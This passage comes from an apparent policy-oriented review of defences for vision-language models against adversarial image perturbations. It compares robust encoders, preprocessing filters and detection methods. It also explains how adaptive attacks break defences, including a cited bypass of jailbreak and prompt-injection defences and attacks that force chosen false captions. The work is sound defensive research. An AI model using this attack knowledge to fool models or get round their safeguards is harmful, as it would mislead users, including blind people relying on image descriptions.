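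With this encoder, LLaVA answered 73.6% of VQAv2 questions correctly on clean images, 52.3% at 2/255 and 37.6% at 4/255. That would be a clear advance on FARE2, which was trained at the same budget. But the FARE scores in the comparison match those in *Robust CLIP* to the last decimal, which suggests that Liu, Gui and colleagues copied them instead of running both defences through the same test. Malik and colleagues compared the two directly under a strong attack and found that AdPO did better than FARE4, but they judged both to be similarly limited.

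AdPO has been more useful in showing that fine-tuning can work beyond CLIP. On Qwen2.5-VL, a newer model with a different encoder, it barely changed VQAv2 accuracy on clean images (84.3% before, 84.1% after) and gave 48.5% under attack. FARE gave 73.8% on clean images and 34.7% under attack. The paper doesn't give the size of the Qwen model or the perturbation budget for this test, so it is hard to judge how strong the attack was.

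### Encoders trained against attacks from the start

Malik and colleagues think these methods limit how robust the new encoder can become, because it has to stay close to the original CLIP to fit into an existing model. To avoid this limit, they took public encoders that had been trained on adversarial images from the start and trained a new LLaVA around each one.

LLaVA's training has two stages. First, the connector learns from captioned pictures to convert the encoder's output into input for the language model. Then the connector and the language model learn together to follow instructions about pictures. Since both parts learn from the new encoder's output, that output need not resemble CLIP's.

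The strongest test, which Malik and colleagues call an ensemble attack, resembles the one in *Robust CLIP*. It attacks each picture using several human captions and then returns at higher precision to the pictures that survived. The weaker test uses one caption and one run of 100 steps. These are the COCO caption scores on 500 pictures:

| Encoder in LLaVA | Clean | Single attack, 4/255 | Single attack, 8/255 | Ensemble attack, 8/255 |
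|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 121.30 | 12.86 | 6.34 | 1.63 |
| FARE4 | 108.69 | 67.22 | 48.55 | 17.91 |
| ViT-B/16 (AT) | 77.31 | 53.46 | 29.34 | 11.34 |
| AdvXL-G | 108.42 | 95.52 | 72.16 | 45.30 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 120.31 | 102.26 | 80.96 | 53.14 |
| AdvXLCLIP-H | 122.66 | 109.73 | 87.79 | 57.23 |

The two AdvXLCLIP encoders were trained the way CLIP was, but on pictures that were attacked during training. With the larger encoder, AdvXLCLIP-H, LLaVA captioned clean pictures as well as it did with the original CLIP. Under the ensemble attack, LLaVA scored more than three times as high with AdvXLCLIP-H as with FARE4. Under the weaker attack at 4/255, its captions for attacked pictures with AdvXLCLIP-H scored slightly higher than its captions for clean pictures with FARE4.

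AdvXLCLIP-L is as big as CLIP's encoder and did nearly as well, so size does not explain the improvement. Malik and colleagues retrained FARE4 to take 336×336-pixel images, as the original CLIP does, so it was not at a disadvantage. The retraining is why its scores differ from those in *Robust CLIP*.

AdvXLCLIP-L's advantage over FARE4, an older encoder of the same size, did not extend to VizWiz. This test uses questions from blind people, the users who most need protection. Under the ensemble attack, LLaVA answered 23.0% correctly with AdvXLCLIP-L and 23.9% with FARE4.

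Malik and colleagues conclude that adversarial training on images and text together matters more than scale. Their evidence is the poor result for ViT-B/16 (AT), an encoder adversarially trained on ImageNet alone. But that encoder was also smaller and had seen far fewer images, so the comparison changes several things at once. They did not include an encoder adversarially trained on web-scale images without captions, which would have been a fairer test.

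AdvXL-G provides a better clue. It had the same kind of training on captioned pictures, followed by adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet. It did worse than AdvXLCLIP-L, which skipped the ImageNet stage, both on clean pictures and under attack. This fits the TeCoA finding that training an encoder on a fixed list of labels makes it less useful for describing pictures.

The paper also describes a test that needs little compute and can screen encoders before anyone builds a whole model. The test fits a linear map from the candidate's encodings to CLIP's, then measures how accurately the mapped encodings classify adversarial images whose pixel values have been changed by up to 1/255 of their range. Encoders trained on web-scale sets of captioned pictures did much better than those trained only on ImageNet, both on this test and later inside LLaVA.

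The improvement changes who can supply the defence. A company that builds a product on an open copy of LLaVA could install FARE itself, but using AdvXLCLIP requires retraining the connector and language model, which is usually a job for the model's developer.

### When adversarial training makes a model worse

Malik and colleagues also tried adversarial training on the whole task, with changes of up to 4/255. They trained the connector and the language model but kept the encoder frozen.

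With the original CLIP encoder, this made the model much worse on clean pictures. Its average caption score over COCO and the similar Flickr30k collection fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and its average accuracy on four sets of questions fell from 54.5% to 36.5%. Its robustness did not improve, as scores under the ensemble attack stayed at or close to zero. Using attacked pictures in both stages of training instead of only the second raised the clean caption score to 60.8 but added no robustness.

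Malik and colleagues attribute this to the encoder's output, which they say was too fragile to learn from. Suppose an attack makes CLIP encode a dog as a bus. The encoder is frozen, so the language model keeps receiving a bus and is penalised whenever it fails to answer "dog". It cannot recover the dog from that encoding, so it probably learns to rely less on the encoder, which would make its descriptions of ordinary pictures worse too. Malik and colleagues say more generally that the training can disrupt the match between vision and language instead of strengthening it. They add that another group, working at the same time, saw the same failure.

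Adversarial training can still help when it is applied to CLIP's encoder, as it is in FARE. The failure came from training every part of the model except the encoder, which is the part the attack exploits.

The same procedure helped when it started from AdvXLCLIP-L. Under the ensemble attack, the average caption score rose from 41.6 to 43.5 and accuracy on questions rose from 25.9% to 30.2%. On clean pictures, the caption score fell from 96.1 to 92.1, which was more than it gained under attack. Accuracy on questions fell by 2.5 percentage points, which was less than it gained. When Malik and colleagues also trained the encoder, the caption score under attack dropped to 35.1, apparently because the new training disturbed the encoder's existing robustness.

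All of these versions, including the one that nearly halved the caption score and stopped no attacks, would have satisfied a rule requiring "adversarial training".

### What still gets through

Even with AdvXLCLIP-H, the ensemble attack at 8/255 cut LLaVA's COCO caption score by 53%. The score is an average, so the drop could mean that most captions became somewhat worse or that about half became useless. On TextVQA, which asks about text in pictures, the model answered fewer than one in five questions correctly under attack, compared with 42% on clean pictures. This gives little reason to trust it to read a medicine label in a stranger's photo.

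An attacker without the model's weights would usually do less damage. But the main transfer tests on commercial models allowed pixel changes of up to 16/255, much larger than these defences were trained to resist. When attackers had the weights and could make changes that large, LLaVA scored 20.2 on COCO with AdPO and 8.2 with FARE.

False descriptions that are close to the truth are a particular problem. Liu, Gui and colleagues show two failures of AdPO. In one, the model described people walking down a busy street as "playing" on it. In the other, it called a woman's white frisbee a white plate. They also found that attacks succeeded more often when the attacker's sentence suited the picture, and note that users are more likely to believe such sentences.

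The tests of FARE give some reassurance. One of the six target sentences was the false claim about vaccination, and the researchers tried to make the model produce it from 25 pictures of patients and syringes, where it would have seemed plausible. Every attempt failed against FARE4. Attacks may be hardest to resist when the attacker needs to change only a word or two.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from research models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters. Schlarmann and colleagues also put their encoders into a 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA. Its COCO score on clean pictures was 101.4 with FARE4, down from 119.1, but they did not attack it because of the computation required. A larger language model might not change the results much, since the attacks work mainly through the encoder. The results are harder to extend to commercial models that have no separate encoder.

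The evidence supports requiring results more than requiring a particular technique. A rule written in 2023 that named a technique would probably have named TeCoA and locked developers into its losses. Developers can do a good deal to protect their users, but so many attacks still succeed that the case for limiting what a fooled model can do remains strong.

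## Input preprocessing, and attackers who know about it

A company that builds on someone else's model often can't retrain it, but it can alter each image before the model receives it. Some defences of this kind take a few milliseconds, barely affect ordinary images and have done very well in published tests. In many of those tests, though, the attacker prepared the images without accounting for the defence.

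### What the defences do

The simplest defences compress or filter the image. JPEG compression stores an image's fine detail less precisely than its broad shapes. A median filter replaces each pixel value with the middle value of its neighbourhood, which removes isolated specks. Total-variation minimisation produces a smoother image that stays close to the original. All of them rely on the attack being in fine detail whose loss a viewer would barely notice.

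Reducing the number of colours shows why preprocessing can protect less than expected. With 4 bits per colour, each value can take only 16 levels, spaced 17 apart on the 0–255 scale. A change of 4 usually disappears in the rounding, but about 4 times in 17 it moves the value to the next level, a change of 17. Averaged over many pixels, the shift is still about 4, so the attack can affect an encoder that adds up small changes across the image nearly as much as before.

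Learned purification uses a second network to turn an altered image back into an ordinary one. ComDefend does this by compressing and rebuilding the image, and DISCO by predicting each pixel's colour from its surroundings. Diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators, can do it by adding enough noise to mask the alteration, then removing the noise step by step. The result should look like a normal photograph, but it may contain details that were not in the original, which would be dangerous if the image showed a medicine label.

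A product can also add random noise and leave it there. If it draws new noise for every image, an attacker cannot predict exactly what the model will receive.

Counter-perturbation makes its own small, calculated change to push the image's encoding away from where the attacker put it. It works best if the product can tell which images need correcting. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FPT-Noise*, do this by adding faint noise (4/255) and strong noise (32/255) to each image and comparing how far its encoding moves:

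$$\tau = \frac{\|f(x+\delta_{\text{strong}})-f(x)\| - \|f(x+\delta_{\text{faint}})-f(x)\|}{\|f(x)\|}$$

Here f(x) is the encoder's output for image x. If that output has length 10, and moves by 1 under faint noise and by 5 under strong noise, τ is 0.4. Encodings of altered images tend to move more, so the method treats any image with τ above 0.32 as altered and applies the full correction.

*Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (CSR; Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) detects altered images by comparing each image's encoding with that of a blurred copy. Blurring changes an ordinary image's encoding little but an altered image's sharply. If the cosine similarity between the two encodings is at least 0.85, CSR leaves the image alone. Otherwise it makes three small adjustments, within 4/255, that move the image's encoding towards the blurred copy's and away from the original's.

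On each of 15 image collections, the detector scored a randomly chosen altered image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one over 95% of the time. If attacks are rare, though, most of the images it flags will be ordinary. That matters little if the product only adjusts flagged images, but a lot if it refuses to describe them.

### Changing the question instead

*PDA* (Xu, Luo and Liu, 2026) changes the user's question and leaves the image as it is. A language model rewords the question in several ways and splits each version into simple questions about single visual facts. The vision-language model answers them all, and a vote or another language model combines the answers. The method needs only the vision-language model's answers, so a company could use it with a commercial model whose weights are secret.

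The method can be slow. With five rewordings and four simple questions for each, the full version calls the vision-language model 20 times and a text model 27 times. The version with the fewest calls doesn't split the rewordings into simple questions, so it calls the vision-language model five times and the text model once.

Xu and colleagues report consistent gains under attack, with small losses on ordinary images. But in a model like LLaVA, the encoder's output is the same whatever the user asks. If an attack makes the encoder represent a dog as a bus, the model will answer all 20 questions as if the image showed a bus. Rewording the question should help more when an attack depends on the exact question, and less against the transfer attacks on commercial models, which worked about equally well with four different requests for a description.

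Warning the model doesn't seem to help much either. Malik and colleagues retested prompts that told LLaVA an image might have been altered, or that it definitely had been. An earlier study had found such prompts useful against a weaker attack. They helped only slightly against the ensemble attack, unless the model already had an adversarially trained encoder.

### Filters on commercial models

The most realistic test of ordinary filters comes from Jia and colleagues, who applied six defences to their altered images before sending them to six commercial models. They used 100 pairs of images per model and did not tailor the attack to the defences. These are the average success rates, alongside those of an older attack, M-Attack-v2:

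| Defence | Jia and colleagues' attack | M-Attack-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 85.5% | 63.8% |
| JPEG compression (quality 75) | 80.3% | 55.7% |
| Fewer colours (4 bits) | 77.8% | 50.8% |
| Total-variation minimisation | 73.7% | 49.5% |
| ComDefend | 61.8% | 37.0% |
| Median filter (3×3 pixels) | 60.5% | 34.3% |
| DISCO | 58.7% | 29.7% |

JPEG compression stopped only about 6% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. DISCO stopped 31%, and the far simpler median filter stopped almost as many. With 600 attempts per defence, the differences between the last three rows in the newer attack's column could easily be due to chance.

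DISCO stopped more than half of the older attack's successes, but a filter that works well one year may stop far fewer attacks the next, even if nobody has designed an attack against it. The companies may already process images in ways they don't disclose. If so, the table's first row includes the effect of those defences.

A median filter might still be worth having in a captioning tool, because it takes little compute and leaves large objects recognisable. But a developer could not reasonably tell a blind user that it makes images from strangers safe.

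### High scores against unaware attackers

Newer test-time defences look much better than these filters. Nie and colleagues compared several on 16 image collections, using CLIP as the classifier. In the table below, TTE combines the results for flipped and cropped copies of an image, TTC is Xing and colleagues' counter-perturbation method, and R-TPT adjusts the text prompts for each image. The table also includes FARE, the adversarially fine-tuned encoder, for comparison. The times are for one image on a single high-end consumer graphics card.

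| Defence | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy, altered by up to 1/255 | Time, ordinary image | Time, altered image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 1.0% | 3.4 ms | 3.4 ms |
| Blurring alone | 56.7% | 34.5% | not given | not given |
| TTE | 63.2% | 23.7% | 5.4 ms | 5.4 ms |
| TTC | 55.0% | 24.5% | 33 ms | 35 ms |
| R-TPT | 63.3% | 51.2% | 176 ms | 176 ms |
| CSR | 62.9% | 58.1% | 4.2 ms | 26 ms |
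| FARE | 50.1% | 48.9% | not given | not given |

CSR seems to offer nearly everything a regulator could want. It lowers ordinary accuracy by less than one percentage point and adds less than a millisecond of processing time for most images. FARE needs no extra step when an image arrives, but its ordinary accuracy is much lower. Deng and colleagues report a similar result for their method, which raised a smaller CLIP model's accuracy from 0.07% to 56.86% under attacks of strength 1/255. On their hardware, the method took 44 milliseconds per image, compared with 26 for TTC.

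CSR also helped full vision-language models. On 300 photographs altered by up to 16/255, it raised LLaVA's captioning accuracy from 21.3% to 64.3%. Against a different attack, it raised Qwen2.5-VL's from 18.0% to 57.0%.

However, these attackers knew nothing about the defences. Deng and colleagues state that their attacker has the model's weights but is unaware of anything the user does to the image. The attacks that Nie and colleagues describe also target the model without CSR.

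Even FARE may have had an easy test in this comparison. On six general image collections, its accuracy fell only from 66.6% to 65.4% under a stronger attack at 4/255. In Deng and colleagues' comparison, a version of FARE lost about 20 percentage points at just 1/255. In tests by Malik and colleagues, LLaVA with FARE lost more than a third of its accuracy on questions at 4/255 when the attacker used that model's weights. The most likely explanation is that Nie and colleagues prepared the images on ordinary CLIP and then gave the same images to every defence. If so, the table shows how well each defence handles images made for an unprotected model, but is weak evidence of which would do best against someone trying to defeat it.

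CSR correctly identified aircraft in 22.7% of ordinary photographs but 31.2% of attacked ones, even though an attack should not make a model more accurate. Nie and colleagues suggest that the alteration carries information about the boundary between right and wrong answers, which CSR exploits. On this account, the attacker used the correct label to push the image away from it, and CSR partly reversed the push. An attacker who knew about CSR would try not to leave that information in the image.

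Deng and colleagues' method also did slightly better against AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, than against a simpler attack (56.86% versus 55.11%). They explain that AutoAttack disturbs the encoding more, which makes the altered images easier to detect. This helps only while attackers don't know what the detector measures.

Some defences fail even when the attacker doesn't know about them. In the same study, TTC's accuracy at 1/255 fell from 39.2% to 6.9% when AutoAttack replaced the simpler attack.

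### What changes when the attacker knows

Let T stand for the preprocessing, f for the model and L for the loss, which grows as the answer gets worse. An unaware attacker chooses the change δ₀ that does most damage to f alone, and the tester then measures the damage after T. An informed attacker looks for the change that does most damage to T and f together. With the same perturbation budget,

$$L\big(f(T(x+\delta_0))\big) \;\le\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f(T(x+\delta))\big)$$

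because δ₀ is one of the changes an informed attacker could choose. A test with an unaware attacker can therefore make a defence look stronger than it is, but never weaker. If T is random, the same holds for the average loss.

The size of the gap depends on the defence. CSR assumes that attacks change an image's fine detail, which is mostly true when their budgets are small. Nie and colleagues found that attacks limited to broad patterns needed changes of 16/255 to do as much damage as fine-detail attacks did at 2/255. The main tests on commercial models use a budget of 16/255, so the assumption is weaker there, although broad changes of that size leave visible wavy marks. When Nie and colleagues tried an attack that shifts the colours of the whole image, CSR's accuracy fell to 3.7%.

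Malik and colleagues tested random noise more directly, by adding it to images before an ordinary LLaVA received them. The attacker knew about the defence but not the exact noise each image would receive, and so prepared images to work on average over many noisy versions, using a range of noise that covered the one in use. Adding noise raised LLaVA's score under the ensemble attack from close to zero to about that of models with adversarially trained encoders, and hardly changed its performance on ordinary images.

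Their explanation is that the encoding of an altered image is unstable. Adding noise to an ordinary photograph of a dog moves its encoding slightly, but the encoding is still recognisably that of a dog. Adding noise to an altered photograph moves its encoding much further, mostly back towards that of a dog. As the noise increased, the average cosine similarity between the encodings of altered images and their originals rose from 0.53 to 0.71.

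This is the best evidence that a simple test-time defence can survive an attacker who knows about it. But Malik and colleagues say the gains "do not extend to fully white-box adaptive adversaries", and they recommend noise only as a practical defence against less informed attackers. Even a fully informed attacker could not predict noise that the product generates afresh each time, so the remaining danger presumably comes from attackers who put more computation into the attack or fit it more closely to the defence. A company that relied on noise would be assuming that nobody would do either.

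One way of using noise does come with a guarantee. In randomised smoothing, which inspired PDA, a classifier labels many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved that if the winning label appears on at least a share p of the copies, with p above one half, no change shorter than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result. Here σ is the strength of the noise, Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies, and the length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. The guarantee holds whatever the attacker knows.

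For images as large as LLaVA's, however, the guarantee covers only very small changes. Suppose that pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25 (heavy grain) and the winning label appears on 99% of the copies. R is then about 0.58, whereas changing all 338,688 values by 4/255 gives a length of about 9.1. If the attacker changes every value equally, the guarantee covers only about a quarter of one brightness level per value. It also applies only to a choice between fixed labels, and a caption can be any sentence.

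### The record of broken defences

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine image-classifier defences that a leading conference had accepted that year. Seven relied on hiding the gradients, which show how each pixel affects the output. New attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh partly. One of the defeated defences used JPEG compression, fewer colours and total-variation minimisation. These make up half of the methods that Jia and colleagues tested eight years later. The classifier's accuracy fell to zero against an attacker who took account of them.

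Researchers then began to include adaptive attacks in their own tests. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, still got past 13 published defences whose designers had tried to test against informed attackers. People who design a defence may not be the best at breaking it, and they have less reason to keep trying once an attack fails.

Diffusion purification seemed more promising because an attacker has to account for a long series of random steps. The first tests handled those steps poorly, which made the defence look stronger than it was. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) retested a leading version on small photographs at 8/255 and measured about 47% accuracy, compared with about 71% in the original paper. *DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) also cut accuracy by more than 20 percentage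 points on the same kind of images. Purification still did far better than no defence, but the retests removed much of its apparent advantage over adversarial training.

Text defences have done no better. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of them over 90% of the time.

These retests are a good reason to treat a high score against an attacker unaware of the defence as provisional. They don't prove that CSR or FPT-Noise would fail completely, since both are newer than most of the retests and work differently from the defences of 2018.

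### Why adversarial training has held up better

Adversarial training, one of the nine defences in the 2018 study, did not depend on hiding gradients, and the study's attacks did not break it. Later attacks have lowered the scores of adversarially trained models, but usually not to near zero.

One reason is that adversarial training puts the defence in the encoder's weights, so a white-box attack automatically takes it into account. The ordinary test is therefore already close to an adaptive one, and training repeats it thousands of times. With preprocessing, the designer usually chooses the filter and the attacker then responds to it.

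Preprocessing also leaves the encoder as easy to fool as before, so an alteration that survives the filter can still fool it. Adversarial training changes how the encoder responds to altered images. In Malik and colleagues' adversarially trained model, the encodings of altered and original images had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 before they added any noise, so there was little for noise to correct.

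Combining the two can help somewhat. In Deng and colleagues' tests, adding FPT-Noise to FARE raised accuracy under attack from 29.1% to 35.4% and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by less than one percentage point, though the attacker was again unaware of the added noise. But extra components don't always add protection. When Malik and colleagues gave LLaVA both an adversarially trained encoder (AdvXL-G) and an ordinary CLIP encoder, its COCO caption score under attack at 4/255 was 18.1, compared with 93.2 for AdvXL-G alone, because the attacker could exploit the weaker CLIP encoder.

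A company that cannot retrain its model may still sensibly filter images or add noise to them, since many attackers will reuse images made for unprotected models. But if a rule named such a defence, attackers would know what to prepare for. The evidence therefore favours requiring a minimum test score instead, but the score would mean little without adaptive tests, in which skilled outsiders attack the defence itself. The evidence also strengthens the case for limiting what a fooled model can do.

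## What the defences cost

Adversarial training protects a model against informed attackers better than filtering does, but it usually makes the model somewhat worse at interpreting ordinary images. Whether the protection is worth that loss depends on how often attackers alter the images the model receives and on which ordinary tasks the model does worse.

### Why robustness can reduce accuracy

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) built an artificial task in which robustness and accuracy unavoidably conflict. A classifier has to tell two kinds of object apart using one strong clue, which is right 95% of the time, and a great many weak clues, each barely better than a coin toss. Averaging the weak clues cancels most of their noise, so together they are right more than 99% of the time.

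Suppose there are 10,000 weak clues. Each is a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0.03 for one kind of object and −0.03 for the other. The average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so it nearly always has the right sign. But an attacker who moves every weak clue by 0.06 can make one kind of object look like the other. The same change barely affects a strong clue, which is either 1 or −1.

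A classifier that is right 99% of the time can fail in at most a fifth of the 5% of cases where the strong clue is wrong. When the clues disagree, it must therefore side with the weak ones at least four times out of five. Shifting the weak clues creates the same disagreement in the other 95% of cases, and the classifier then answers correctly in at most a fifth of them, or 19% of the total. In general,

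$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

where p is the reliability of the strong clue and δ is the classifier's error rate on unaltered inputs. A classifier that settles for 96% clean accuracy can reach at most 76% under attack, and one that uses only the strong clue gets 95% on both. More training data does not change the limit.

A model identifying a dog in a photograph might use a strong clue, such as the animal's outline, and weak ones, such as faint patterns in its fur. Adversarial training teaches the model to ignore the patterns, so it makes some mistakes that they would have helped it avoid.

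Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error rate under attack into two parts:

$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}$$

Natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that an allowed change can push across the boundary between classes. The TRADES training method has a setting that controls how much weight each error receives. Fine-tuning FARE at 2/255 instead of 4/255 is a cruder way to balance the two.

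Zhang and colleagues also describe a task in which the two classes alternate in very narrow stripes. The best ordinary classifier makes no mistakes on unaltered inputs but fails on every attacked one, because a small change can always move an input into the next stripe. Photographs are seldom like that, since changing pixel values by 4/255 does not turn a picture of one object into a picture of another. The theory proves that a conflict between accuracy and robustness can be unavoidable, but not that it is unavoidable for the pictures people give to vision-language models.

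### Whether scale removes the conflict

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues used hundreds of training runs in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) to estimate how much scaling up could improve robustness on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. Their best model scored 93.7% on clean pictures, while the best undefended classifiers get nearly 100%. It scored 73.7% under attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. They predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, and that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips.

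People also scored only about 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues judged that 727 of the 2,629 altered pictures that fooled the best model no longer clearly showed the labelled object, so some of the apparent failure comes from the test. However, the only human judges were three members of the team, and the pictures were far smaller than the ones LLaVA takes.

Results for vision-language models are more encouraging. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a CLIP-style encoder on attacked web images from the start and reported "little-to-no" loss of performance on clean images. LLaVA scored slightly lower with this encoder than with the original CLIP on all seven tests of ordinary use, for example 75.9% against 76.6% on VQAv2. But the new encoder is about twice the size of CLIP's and was trained on a different, larger dataset. An ordinary encoder of the same size, trained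 on the same data, might have scored higher still, so the comparison probably understates how much the defence reduced performance.

Harder training also brought the trade-off back. Tuning the whole model against attacks of 8/255 raised its VQAv2 accuracy at that strength from 41.1% to 52.4%, but cut its accuracy on clean images from 74.8% to 69.5%. So scale seems to improve both kinds of accuracy without removing the trade-off between them.

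Two papers from 2026 suggest that developers can avoid part of the loss. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) used weaker attacks during training on images so close to the line between two classes that a tenth of the usual perturbation could change their classification. This improved clean accuracy and barely changed robustness, though the experiments used small images and simple classifiers. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) reports that robustness and clean accuracy in vision-language models depend partly on different layers, and that a method based on this finding had a minimal effect on clean performance across 18 benchmarks.

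### How many attacks would justify the loss

Published test scores can fill in the earlier comparison of a defence's benefits and drawbacks. Let q be the share of incoming images that attackers have altered, L the percentage points of accuracy that the defence loses on the other images, and G the points it gains on the altered ones. If a mistake on an altered image does r times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the defence is worthwhile when

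$$q > \frac{L}{L + rG}$$

On VQAv2, FARE4 lowered LLaVA's accuracy by 6.2 points on clean images and raised it by 30.5 points under attack at 4/255. If all mistakes are equally harmful, the defence reduces total harm only when attackers have altered more than 6.2/(6.2 + 30.5), or 17%, of the images. If a mistake on an altered image is 100 times as harmful, the threshold falls to 0.2%.

The table repeats the calculation for questions about text in pictures (TextVQA), using Malik and colleagues' results under their strongest attack at 8/255.

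| Encoder and test | Points lost, clean | Points gained, attacked | Threshold, equal harm | Threshold, 100 times the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARE4, VQAv2 (4/255) | 6.2 | 30.5 | 17% | 0.20% |
| FARE4, TextVQA (8/255) | 11.9 | 5.7 | 68% | 2.1% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, TextVQA (8/255) | 3.9 | 16.4 | 19% | 0.24% |
| AdvXLCLIP-H, TextVQA (8/255) | 0.6 | 17.8 | 3.3% | 0.03% |

For a product that reads text, the choice of encoder changes the threshold by a factor of 20. The last row makes the defence look better than it should, though, because AdvXLCLIP-H is larger than the CLIP encoder it replaces. AdvXLCLIP-L is the same size as CLIP's encoder and has a threshold close to that of FARE4 on VQAv2. The 0.6-point loss is also uncertain, because it amounts to only about three questions in a sample of 500. If the true loss were 3 points, the threshold would be about 14%.

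These thresholds assume that the test pictures resemble what users submit and that every attacker has the model's weights. Many attackers would reuse images made for other models, and FARE defends much better against those. Based on COCO caption scores, only a rough measure of mistakes, FARE4's threshold at equal harm is 26% when attackers have the weights and 14% when they reuse images made for OpenFlamingo.

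The figure of 100 times the harm also fits some attacks better than others. An attack meant to cause any mistake may only make a model miscount some chairs. Serious harm is more likely when the attacker chooses the model's words. FARE4 did far better against those attacks, stopping all 150 attempts at 4/255 that had succeeded against the original encoder. If the gain is 100 points instead of 30.5, the threshold falls to about 0.06%, or one image in 1,600.

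The most doubtful assumption is that attackers do not respond to the defence. Some would give up, and a regulator who then saw few attacks might wrongly conclude that the defence had been unnecessary. Others would make larger changes or pick tasks where the defended model is still weak, which would reduce G. The thresholds are therefore most useful for comparing defences and products, and nobody knows q well enough to set a legal limit from them.

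### Which tasks lose most

Average accuracy can hide large losses on particular tasks. Schlarmann and colleagues found that FARE4 lowered LLaVA's accuracy on science questions only from 64.5% to 62.3%, but lowered its TextVQA accuracy from 37.1% to 27.6%, a loss of about a quarter of its correct answers. Malik and colleagues retrained FARE4 for larger images and still found a loss of more than a quarter, so low resolution does not explain the drop. When used as a classifier without a language model, FARE4 scored 18.3% on satellite photographs, compared with 62.6% for the original CLIP, but it did slightly better than CLIP on Caltech101, a collection of everyday objects.

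A likely reason is that adversarial training teaches an encoder to ignore the fine detail that distinguishes one character from another. A "3" and an "8" differ by a few small strokes, whereas a dog is still recognisable without the texture of its fur.

Filtering and compressing images could cause similar problems. *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (2026) tested vision-language models on images degraded in five ways at three levels of severity. Accuracy fell more on charts, tables and geometry diagrams than on documents or text in everyday scenes. A company that filters every image might notice no problem with holiday photographs while its model misreads the figures in bank statements.

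The evidence for blind users is mixed. On VizWiz, a set of questions asked by blind people, LLaVA scored 43.7% with FARE4 and 43.6% with the original CLIP, and Wang, Xie and colleagues also found no loss. On those figures, the defence would be worth having however rare attacks were. But many VizWiz photographs are blurred or badly framed, so the expected answer is often that the question is unanswerable, and a weaker encoder may do just as well at giving that answer. The TextVQA result is more relevant to people who use a captioning tool to read letters, labels and signs.

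The newer encoders lose much less accuracy on reading text. With Wang, Xie and colleagues' encoder, LLaVA's TextVQA accuracy was 45.1%, compared with 46.1% with the original encoder. After the extra training against attacks of 8/255, it fell to 38.9%, a much larger drop than on most of the other tests. A rule that set only a minimum average accuracy would let a developer make a model more robust even if it became worse for people who need text read to them.

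### Computing costs

Adversarial training takes more computation than ordinary training because the developer has to attack each picture before the model learns from it. Each attack step runs the picture forward through the model, then works backward to find how each pixel affects the loss. Ten attack steps and one ordinary update would take about 11 times as many passes as the update alone. The increase in computation can be a little smaller because attack steps do not need to calculate how to adjust the weights. Bartoldson and colleagues put the total at nine times that of ordinary training.

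FARE still takes little compute because it trains on few pictures. Two rounds through ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs, with ten attack steps each, require about 28 million passes through the model. CLIP's original training covered 400 million pictures 32 times, or 12.8 billion passes. Schlarmann and colleagues put FARE's training compute at about 0.2% of CLIP's.

*Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) reports training times for a similar kind of fine-tuning. An encoder the size of LLaVA's took about six days on four A100 chips, and a smaller one took ten hours on one chip. If renting an A100 cost $2 an hour, the larger job would cost about $1,200. Writing captions for the training pictures took another ten days on two chips. A university group or a small company could afford this, and a company content with FARE can download the finished encoder.

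Training against attacks at web scale takes much more computation. Wang, Xie and colleagues write that adversarial training often adds five to ten times the computation to CLIP training, which already needs a lot. They saved some of it by starting with small pictures and weak attacks. They trained their encoder on 5.12 billion pictures at 112×112 pixels with two attack steps each, then on far fewer at larger sizes with three or four steps. This took about a week on a TPU v4-512 pod, a cluster of a few hundred of Google's AI chips. Tuning LLaVA against attacks afterwards took another day and a half on 32 smaller chips.

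A large developer or a national laboratory can pay to train a robust encoder, but most companies that deploy a model cannot. They would not all have to, because one publisher can train an encoder and share it, as happened with AdvXLCLIP. This is another reason, a practical one, to put the duty on publishers of popular encoders. Developers whose models have no separate encoder could not share the cost in this way.

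It is unclear how the cost would grow for the largest models. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found that extra computation helped adversarial training of image classifiers less than it helped ordinary training. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reported more encouraging results, but for text. Larger spam classifiers needed less defensive training, relative to their original training, to bring an attack's success rate below 10%. When the training used a weaker attack, no model of any size reached that target, so a developer who chooses a weaker attack to save money may pay for training that never gives the required protection.

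### Other side effects

Some defended models report objects that are not in the picture or miss objects that are. The POPE test measures this with questions about whether a particular object is present. Its score, from 0 to 100, reflects how well the model's "yes" answers match the objects in the picture. In Schlarmann and colleagues' tests, LLaVA scored 84.5 with the original CLIP, 76.3 with FARE4 and 72.2 with TeCoA4.

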